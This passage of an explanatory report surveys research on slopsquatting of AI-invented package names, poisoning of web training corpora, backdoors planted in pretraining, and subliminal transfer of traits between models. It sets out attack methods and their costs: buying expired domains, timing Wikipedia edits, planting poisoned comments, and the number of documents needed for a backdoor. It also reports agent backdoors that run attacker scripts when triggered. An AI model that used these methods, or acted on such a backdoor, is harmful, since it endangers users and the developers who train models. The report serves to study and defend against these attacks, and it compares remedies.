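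Neither 2026 study tested coding agents that can look up a package before installing it. The closest evidence is about GitHub repositories. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular repositories. The researchers then tested coding assistants such as Cursor, Cline and GitHub Copilot. Although these assistants could have searched for the right address, they fetched a repository the researchers controlled in 7 to 20 out of 20 attempts. The rate for ordinary packages is probably much lower, because the researchers had chosen a recent project that models tended to get wrong.

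### Why repetition matters more than the rate

The risk from invented package names depends on how often a model repeats them as well as how often it invents them. Suppose one model invents a fifth of the package names it gives but never invents the same one twice. An attacker who registers one of those names will reach nobody. If a second model invents only one name in a thousand, but always the same one, a single registration could eventually reach many of its users.

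Models repeat some invented package names often and others rarely or never. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker can therefore find names that recur by repeatedly asking ordinary programming questions. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found less repetition, 14% to 24% depending on the model, but it used only 20 questions and his write-up doesn't define the measure.

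Different models also invent some of the same names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested had invented. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 invented names in his data but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42%. Some of this difference is expected, because a name invented by all five models must have at least five mentions. Even so, the 104 names averaged 26 mentions each, compared with fewer than two for the others. Churilov's experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees, which gives a rough idea of what an attacker would pay for a similar list.

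Churilov suggests that the models learned the same wrong names from the same tutorials and forum posts, or extended a naming convention too far. About half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by a single character, whereas only 13% of the invented names in the 2024 results were within two characters of a real one. The names most useful to an attacker may therefore resemble ordinary typosquatting, and existing defences will catch some of them. npm already rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones.

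A language model can write fluent, detailed instructions for a tool that has never existed, and can give the same wrong name to thousands of users. People also mistype names in predictable ways, but they seldom write such instructions.

### Two harmless packages

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado showed that an invented package name could attract real downloads. One name that came up in his tests was "huggingface-cli", a Python package that didn't exist. The correct package is huggingface_hub, which gives programmers access to the models on Hugging Face. He uploaded an empty package under the invented name and a second one called "blabladsa123". Automated scanners download every new package, so he used the second package to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. In three months the first package had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic.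 It also appeared in the installation instructions in a repository for research by the Chinese company Alibaba.

As in the Cline case, the number of downloads is not a count of people or machines. The experiment shows that the name would have been useful to an attacker, but not how many of the 30,000 downloads came from AI advice. The real package installed a command called huggingface-cli, so a person, including whoever wrote Alibaba's instructions, could easily have guessed the wrong package name without AI.

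The second case has a much clearer origin. On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written skills (instruction files that agents load) to a public GitHub repository. At least two of them told agents to run "react-codeshift" with npx, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. No such package existed, and the model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

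Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the name was in 237 repositories by January 2026. Nearly all the copies came from forking, which duplicates a whole repository in one click, rather than from independent mistakes. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone else had translated it into Japanese without noticing the problem. None of the repositories was major.

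Eriksen, who works for Aikido, registered the name himself on 14 January with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, within the 60 to 100 per version that Aikido regards as background noise. Over the next five days it had 12 more. Eriksen attributes these 12 to agents following the skill, since downloads of a package that nobody uses normally drop to zero. This is a reasonable guess, but people who copied the command could also account for them.

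A security audit on skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) describes the skill as running the real jscodeshift, so it seems to have been corrected at its source by March. Forks don't update automatically, so old copies may still contain the invented name. Those copies are harmless as long as Aikido keeps the placeholder.

### Evidence of real attacks

Nobody was harmed in either case. To show that slopsquatting has hurt someone, an investigator would need evidence that a model suggested a package name, an attacker then registered it with malicious code, and a victim installed it because of the suggestion.

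Churilov's data come closest. About six months after his models had produced the 2,282 names, he checked the registries and found that 25 of them now existed. Two of these packages were empty, one had been an npm package with malware, which npm had removed, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. A model had clearly suggested the malware package's name before the attack, but there is no sign that the attacker got the name from a model, or that anyone installed the package on a model's advice.

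The 1% registration rate is also hard to interpret because people register new packages all the time, and the study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested. After accidentally leaving his list of shared names on the web for six months, Churilov tested whether this had led to more registrations. Outsiders registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, so attackers don't seem to have rushed to use the list. But the test would have reliably detected only a large effect.

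Press reports have linked two larger campaigns to slopsquatting. According to Root.cz, the company Koi Security made this link for PhantomRaven, a set of malicious npm packages uncovered in October 2025. Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours in August 2026. The packages delivered a remote-control program and a data stealer, and their names resembled those a model might invent. The resemblance is weak evidence of slopsquatting, because attackers chose plausible names long before language models existed.

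### Comparing the remedies

The usual advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. This check misses the dangerous case, in which an attacker has registered a package under the invented name. It only catches names that nobody has registered, and trying to install those would fail harmlessly anyway. The table compares this check with other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Attacker has just registered the name | Name belongs to an old, unrelated package |
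|---|---|---|
| Check that the package exists | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Minimum package age | Blocks it until it is old enough | Lets it through |
| Lockfile | Lets it through if the agent can add packages | Lets it through if the agent can add packages |
| Approved list | Blocks it | Blocks it unless someone approved it by mistake |
| Reservation by the registry | Too late | No effect |

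The situation in the last column is common. For *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package that does this is tabula-py, while tabula formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small local models already existed on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality squats. Studies that count only missing packages leave out this kind of mistake.

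Checking that a package exists is still useful for authors. If the person who published the 47 skills had checked, the invented name would not have reached 237 repositories.

Other defences try to make models invent fewer package names. Giving models a list of relevant packages with each question reduced the invention rate from 24.7% to 11.5% in the test of eight models. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one model on its valid answers and cut its rate from 16% to under 3%, but its score on a standard coding test fell by half. A later method uses the registry to decide which names are right, so an attacker who registers an invented name first can make the method accept it.

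A minimum age gives the registry time to find and remove malware. An attacker can wait out that period, so the rule should apply to each version, not just to the package. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who published three inactive versions of a package before releasing one that ran its malicious code. A check on the package's age alone could have accepted the fourth version on its first day.

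A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, so that later installations get the same code. This protects against a malicious update to a package the project already has. But if an agent adds an invented name that an attacker has registered, the lockfile records the attacker's version. A lockfile therefore helps against slopsquatting only if a person has to approve each addition. It doesn't cover one-off commands, such as the npx command in the skills, which run outside the project's list of packages.

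The strongest of these safeguards is to let an agent install only packages on an approved list. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and point out that they need constant updating. These drawbacks matter for a programmer who tries new packages every week, but they seem acceptable for an agent that installs software unattended. Whoever approves a new package should check what it does and who publishes it, since tabula would pass a check of its name and age.

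Registries can protect all users by preventing outsiders from registering a name. On npm, only the organisation that owns a prefix can register names that begin with it, and Lanyado found that the .NET registry does the same for prefixes such as Microsoft and Google. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of his shared list, with more than 100 Python names, and PyPI's security team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of them.

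No registry could reserve every name a model might invent, but reserving the 104 shared names would have covered 42% of the mentions of invented packages in Churilov's data. Attackers can no longer register some of these names, so fewer remain to be reserved. The share would be lower for other questions and other models, and because new models will invent different names, someone would have to repeat the measurement for each generation. A registry could afford the roughly $1,160 this would cost each time.

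## Poisoned documents in training corpora

Slopsquatting relies on mistakes that models already make, whereas in data poisoning an attacker tries to create the mistake by publishing text where developers will collect it for training. The most studied form is the backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a rare phrase. Developers don't know the trigger, so they are unlikely to find a backdoor with ordinary tests.

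### How a web page becomes training text

Suppose Common Crawl has stored the kettle shop's page and a developer is building a training corpus from the archive. Software first extracts the main text from the HTML. It then drops pages that come from blocked addresses, are in the wrong language, or are very short, repetitive or full of symbols. Another step removes duplicates, and a quality model scores what is left. Finally, the developer mixes the surviving web text with other material. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's description of its own model, lists code, PDF documents and text that other models had generated.

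Most crawled pages are removed before training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose training data began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Earlier steps cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, while a blocklist of spam and adult sites removed only about 5% of the rest.

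Software finds exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. A method called MinHash finds near-copies. It splits each document into short overlapping sequences of words and estimates how similar two documents are:

similarity = sequences found in both / sequences found in either

Deduplication software measures how many sequences of text two pages share, and keeps only one of the pages if the overlap is above a threshold. Two pages that make the same false claim in different words share hardly any sequences, so both stay in the corpus.

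An outsider can't change any of these steps. They can only control what a page contains when the crawler arrives, either on their own site or through a comment or wiki edit on someone else's. But several developers publish their filters, so an outsider can test their text against them before posting it.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Someone who publishes a page normally can't know whether it will end up in a particular dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make this far more predictable.

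One poisoning attack exploits datasets that list the web addresses of content instead of storing the content itself. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. If the domain that hosts an image has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset later. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. A similar dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some of the domains had already expired.

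The team bought expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each of ten target images. A model trained on this copy gave 60% of the target images the wrong label the team had chosen. The team checked two of the datasets for signs of real poisoning and found none.

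This trick matters less for text. A corpus built from Common Crawl contains the text itself, so buying a domain later doesn't change the corpus. The buyer could still get new text into a future snapshot, but that text might not pass the filters.

The other method targets Wikipedia, which developers usually take from the site's periodic snapshots. Software copies the English articles in a fixed order, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month, and works at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach a given article:

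predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of that snapshot)

Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. Editors undo a lot of vandalism within minutes, but about a third of their reversions take more than an hour. The snapshot also keeps a bad edit even if an editor removes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They made no edits to test this, and the estimate doesn't account for the bans and rate limits that would soon stop anyone who edited thousands of articles. An attacker who made only a few hundred edits would be less likely to be stopped.

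| Proposed remedy | Expected effect | Adoption reported by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash of every image | Reveals any later change | Six datasets |
| Check the hashes during download | Discards changed images | Optional in img2dataset, the most popular download tool |
| Copy Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours | Protects about 90% of articles from a badly timed edit | None, though Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem |
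| Hold each snapshot for a day and apply moderators' corrections | Catches about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes | None |

The hash check is optional because websites resize and re-encode images all the time, so it mostly discards harmless ones. One of the datasets originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three later datasets came out without hashes. A hash also shows only that a file hasn't changed since the dataset's maker collected it, so it gives no protection if the attacker's text was already there, which is the more likely case for text corpora.

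### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the corpus. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously measured poison as a share of the corpus, which made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could place.

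Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write nonsense after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded output. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

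The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The share of poisoned tokens was therefore

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The result was the same for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and for poisoning done while fine-tuning an existing model. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to correct what the model has learned. Larger models also learn more from each example.

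*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. The researchers planted short texts that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the trained model preferred the favoured company. They fixed the share of poison in the training data. Because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the amount of poison can be calculated from that share and the model's size.

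| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even when the poison's share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. This experiment used no trigger, so the pattern isn't limited to backdoors.

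Both teams used models much smaller than the frontier ones. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000003%, nearly 60 times below the lowest share that worked for Souly and colleagues. The number of documents needed may stay the same at that scale, but nobody has shown it. The backdoor was also mild, since a model that writes nonsense after a strange phrase is mostly a nuisance. The team say more complex behaviours might need more documents.

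### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, but an outsider's text has to survive the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The team replaced real comments in stored pages with their own text, which survived extraction 71.9% of the time. Of those pages, 5.5% then passed the filters used for Olmo 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

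0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would need to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section and a script can skip them, so the attacker would have to post on only about 6,300 pages (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). The real number would be higher, since some sites require a login and moderators delete spam. The team posted only on its own test sites.

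It is also doubtful whether 250 comments would be enough. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about a thirtieth of the text in the earlier experiment's 250 documents. Nobody seems to have tested whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more.

Fluent poisoned text would probably survive data preparation more often than nonsense. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

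Some website owners already publish poisoned text to punish companies that collect their pages without permission. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three tools for this. One is Poison Fountain, a service that generates technical text and code with deliberate errors. The other two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Human reviewers found errors in 68% of a sample of Poison Fountain's documents. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

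These filters check a text's form, not its content. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph of nonsensical tarpit text raised its survival rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. Using a language model to check content isn't an easy fix. Six models given the same instructions as the human checkers agreed with them only weakly to moderately (0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92.

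Common Crawl's snapshots for the first half of 2026 contained 564 different documents from three such sites, all run by the people who had built the tools. One page from 2025 was also in FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers use for training. The 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 that sufficed for a backdoor, because only 14 came from Poison Fountain, the rest were tarpit pages, and none of the tools is designed to teach a model a particular response to a trigger. But the documents do show that machine-generated junk reaches the archive even when its creators announce it publicly.

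### What survives later training

After pretraining, in which a model learns from the corpus, developers train it further on selected examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This stage, called post-training, could remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

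In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process with a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The team, several of whom work at Anthropic or were in its fellowship programme, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data.

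They tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an employee's ordinary request without the attacker doing anything. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

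| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts and scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests. Because models of all three sizes were trained on the same documents, the increase from left to right is due to model size, not the amount of poisoned data.

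The 92.7% is less alarming than it looks, because an agent that issued the command in only 8% of single attempts on each prompt would get about the same score over 32 attempts (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). The true single-attempt rate could be much higher, but it can't be determined from the 32-attempt score alone. Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt score is the right measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once, which is fair for a trigger that many users will produce many times.

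The amount of poison needed is a bigger limitation. At 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the team cut this to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the unusual characters on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough for the nonsense backdoor. So 250 documents may not be enough for a backdoor that runs commands. However, the team didn't try smaller amounts with the file-path trigger, which was far more effective.

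Other experiments give mixed results on whether the effects of poisoning persist through later training. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of the preference for one company. It removed more in larger models, which is the opposite of the trend in the table above. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. A clean round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated it. The same kind of training left the command backdoor almost unchanged, at 92.0% before and 91.3% after.

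Both experiments took their preference data from the same public collection of harmless and harmful answers. The results may have differed because post-training mainly corrects behaviour that its examples cover. Examples of refusing harmful requests train the model directly against a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but have little to do with what an agent types when it sees a certain file path. This wouldn't explain why the company preferences faded, since chat examples presumably contain little about Citroën. The experiments also used different models and training methods, which could account for some of the differences in results.

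Pretraining text can have lasting effects on a model even when no attacker planted it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about how AI systems behave influenced models' own behaviour even after post-training. Separately, data that looks harmless can also change a model.

### What AI writing changes

AI writing adds little to the simplest backdoor attack, because a short script can produce random tokens and one person could write 250 ordinary documents in a few weeks. It becomes important when an attack needs hundreds of thousands of documents that make the same point without looking alike.

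Hu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write their poisoned documents. They first had it list 20 technical fields with 500 topics each, and 50 document styles, such as changelogs and forum answers. This gives 20 × 500 × 50 = 500,000 combinations, about the number of documents in the corpus. At 200 tokens per document, the whole set comes to 100 million tokens, which would cost about $1,500 to generate at $15 per million output tokens, not counting the prompts.

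The most effective documents stated in ordinary technical prose that the trigger called for the command, as if describing normal practice. With the file-path trigger, these documents reached the 92.7% in the table, while documents that imitated conversations with an assistant reached 3.2%. The effective documents are also harder to filter, because a changelog entry looks like millions of others and lacks the recognisable layout of a conversation.

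The team conclude that such poison is hard to filter out, which is likely, but they didn't measure it, since they added the documents to a corpus that was already filtered. Graf and colleagues ran a duplicate filter and it made no difference, but their comments were inside different web pages, so the full documents were never near-copies. For a comment attack, varied wording would help mainly against filters that look for repeated passages. Zhang and colleagues' work on Poison Fountain is the closest to a direct test, since 98% of the responses they collected were unique and most of the code passed. No study seems to have taken one attack and compared the survival of many AI-written versions with that of a few texts copied many times.

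If wording doesn't reliably identify poisoned documents, developers can pay more attention to where text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots to see what has been added. These measures would make the comment attack much harder, but developers would lose some useful discussions. They wouldn't stop attackers who publish on their own sites.

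Carlini and colleagues also raised the possibility of trusting information from the open web only if it appears on many different websites. This idea was more promising in 2023 than it is now, because a language model can fill many sites with the same claim in different words. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to accept that some poisoned data will get through and to check each command before it runs.

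## Traits passed on through AI-written training data

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that never mentions the trait, whereas a poisoned document normally contains what the attacker wants the model to learn, such as a command or a false claim. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and Nature published the study in April 2026. The effect matters because developers often train models on other models' output and check its safety by reading it or filtering its content.

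### Owls in lists of numbers

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same model. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and they then discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

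Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, an aggregator's summary, puts the rate at over 60%, compared with about 12% without the trait. Traits also passed through code and simple mathematical working. In another test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it had harmful tendencies. Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* reports that the teacher's student gave harmful answers too, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

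In the most informative control, the team trained a different student, a Qwen model, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the effect fell almost to zero, according to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). If the filter had missed a readable clue to the trait, the Qwen student should have picked it up too. The signal therefore seems to depend on something the teacher and student share. In IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said that "we don't know exactly how it works".

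### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the main steps of a calculation that shows why a shared starting point matters when parameter changes are very small. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*.

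The student learns by reducing this difference. If its own parameters have changed by *s*, the squared error is

error = ½|*Js* − *Jd*|²

At the start, *s* is zero and the slope of the error is −*JᵀJd*, where *Jᵀ* is the table with its rows and columns swapped. Training moves the student against the slope, so with a learning rate η its first step is

*s* = η*JᵀJd*

The inner product of this step with *d* shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

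*d* · *s* = η(*Jd*) · (*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's first training step never points away from the teacher's change, *d*, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher got its trait in a single small training step, *d* is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. Moving the student partly along *d* therefore strengthens the trait in the student too, as Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

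A model with two parameters shows how weak this guarantee is. Suppose the teacher's parameters changed by *d* = (0.3, 0.1), and the model's one output rises by 2 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Then *Jd* = 0.5 and the student moves in the direction (1, −0.5). This direction has a positive inner product with *d*, 0.25, but the student's second parameter decreases while the teacher's increased. If the teacher's training took many steps and the trait depends only on the second parameter, the student has moved away from the trait.

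The result also doesn't show how large the effect is. If *Jd* is zero, the training prompts don't reveal the teacher's change and the student learns nothing from it. Zhang and Chen found something close to this in small image classifiers. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had a student with the same starting point copy only its answers about handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on hardly any of the confusion, while a simpler type of network passed on about 41% of it.

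Real training takes many steps, and *J* changes along the way, so later steps may go in other directions. A language model also learns from sampled text, which carries less information than the exact outputs used in the calculation. The calculation doesn't apply to a student with a different starting point. Such a student's outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, so there is no general reason to expect its first step to follow *d*.

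### Conditions for transfer

In language models, changes to the training method can easily remove the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment with open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, and its rank sets the size of the add-on. A Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the team trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

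The result also depended on the standing instructions. The rate was 50.4% when training and testing both used the same default text, which introduces the model as Qwen, and 12.9% when the test omitted that text. When the team replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing, the highest rate rose to 75.8%.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), in which AI agents investigated the phenomenon, found the same rise and fall with LoRA rank. Calling the whole effect an artifact still seems too strong, because it also occurs in small image networks trained without LoRA, but the word may be fair for number lists and open language models. Nief and colleagues point out that the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

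An attacker can't pass on just any trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared subliminal learning with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to bring out a trait. Traits that steering couldn't bring out, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, also failed to pass from the teacher model to the student model.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, which made the transfer of traits stronger. This suggests that the signal relies partly on accidental links between numbers and traits, which another model wouldn't share.

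### Transfer between different models

The effect is much weaker when the student and teacher have different base models, but it doesn't always disappear. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

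Traits pass between models much more easily through ordinary prose, and Draganov and colleagues used this for deliberate poisoning. Their teacher models, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave short answers to general questions while instructed to favour a target such as the United Kingdom. The team removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment. Student models from several companies still learned the preference from the remaining answers, while those trained on unpoisoned answers almost never named the target.

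The team then tried to remove the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on Gemma's answers.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Filtered by a model that knew about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

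Each figure comes from only about 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance, but paraphrasing seems to have helped a little and filtering hardly at all. The filtering model was given the target and the method but flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers. Of the 11 defences, the most successful against a single target was a classifier trained on examples of the poison. It stopped the Stalin attack on a smaller student but not the other three.

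This effect probably differs somewhat from the one with the owl numbers. The calculation with *d* and *J* doesn't explain it, since the models had different starting points. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects, so a faint tone can carry over. In one answer that their filter caught, a list of things people forget for parties, the paraphrasing model had changed "bin liners" to "trash bags". Thousands of fainter hints of this kind could add up to a preference for Britain.

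### A number that makes agents think of lions

A related effect needs no training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for three-digit numbers that made a Qwen model favour a particular animal when instructed to love the number. One number, 613, made the model more likely to name lions. The researchers gave the number to the first of six agents and told that agent to spread its enthusiasm. Each agent wrote to the next, and the researchers discarded the rare conversations that mentioned the animal.

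Any conversation about a number can change the answer to a question about animals, so the team repeated the test with random numbers. With the ten numbers most strongly linked to lions, the first agent named lions an average of 20 times as often as with random numbers. For the sixth agent, the ratio was about 2. The sixth agent's average ratio for each of the other nine animals was between 1.0 and 2.0. The team found a statistically significant difference for only three of the ten animals.

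*Thought Virus* also looked for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. In a chain of three agents, the last one got 73.8% of 684 questions right with the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% with the "truthful" ones, a difference of about three questions. An agent that had no conversation got 78.7%, so talking about numbers lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. A later version of the paper, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the subtitle with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits the results better.

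Unlike the openly persuasive texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, these messages don't show how they affect the reader, though a person checking them would notice agents promoting a number for no reason. The link between 613 and lions is also specific to one model, so an agent running on another could pass the number on without changing its own answers about lions. Because no training takes place, the bias may disappear once the messages leave an agent's context.

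### How much of this applies to public text

The experiments don't show that ordinary web pages pass traits between models. In most of them, every training example came from one teacher with one trait. A web corpus mixes people with many models, each following different instructions. In the small-step calculation, text from several models with the same starting point would move the student roughly in the direction

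*JᵀJ*(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …)

where each *w* is a model's share of the text and each *d* its change, assuming similar prompts. Changes in different directions partly cancel, so one shop's owl-loving assistant would hardly matter. A habit common to all copies of a popular model wouldn't cancel, and could reach a later model built on the same base.

Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, in contrast to the backdoors that needed a near-constant number of documents. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Both sets were 40% poisoned, and an attacker can't supply that share of the text on the web.

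Pretraining also begins with random parameters, so the student doesn't share the teacher's starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested transfer between copies of small models saved at different stages of pretraining. Transfer was weak between two early copies and generally grew stronger the later either copy was saved. Web text that a developer adds late in training may therefore matter more than text used at the beginning.

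The greater risk is in published collections of model answers, which developers download to fine-tune their own models. One person can generate a whole collection with one model, which is very close to the conditions of the experiments. The text must be AI-written for this risk to arise, because the number experiments work by copying one model's statistical habits into another, and a person who loves owls and types random numbers shares no parameters with the student model.

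### What a filter can't see, and what a record would add

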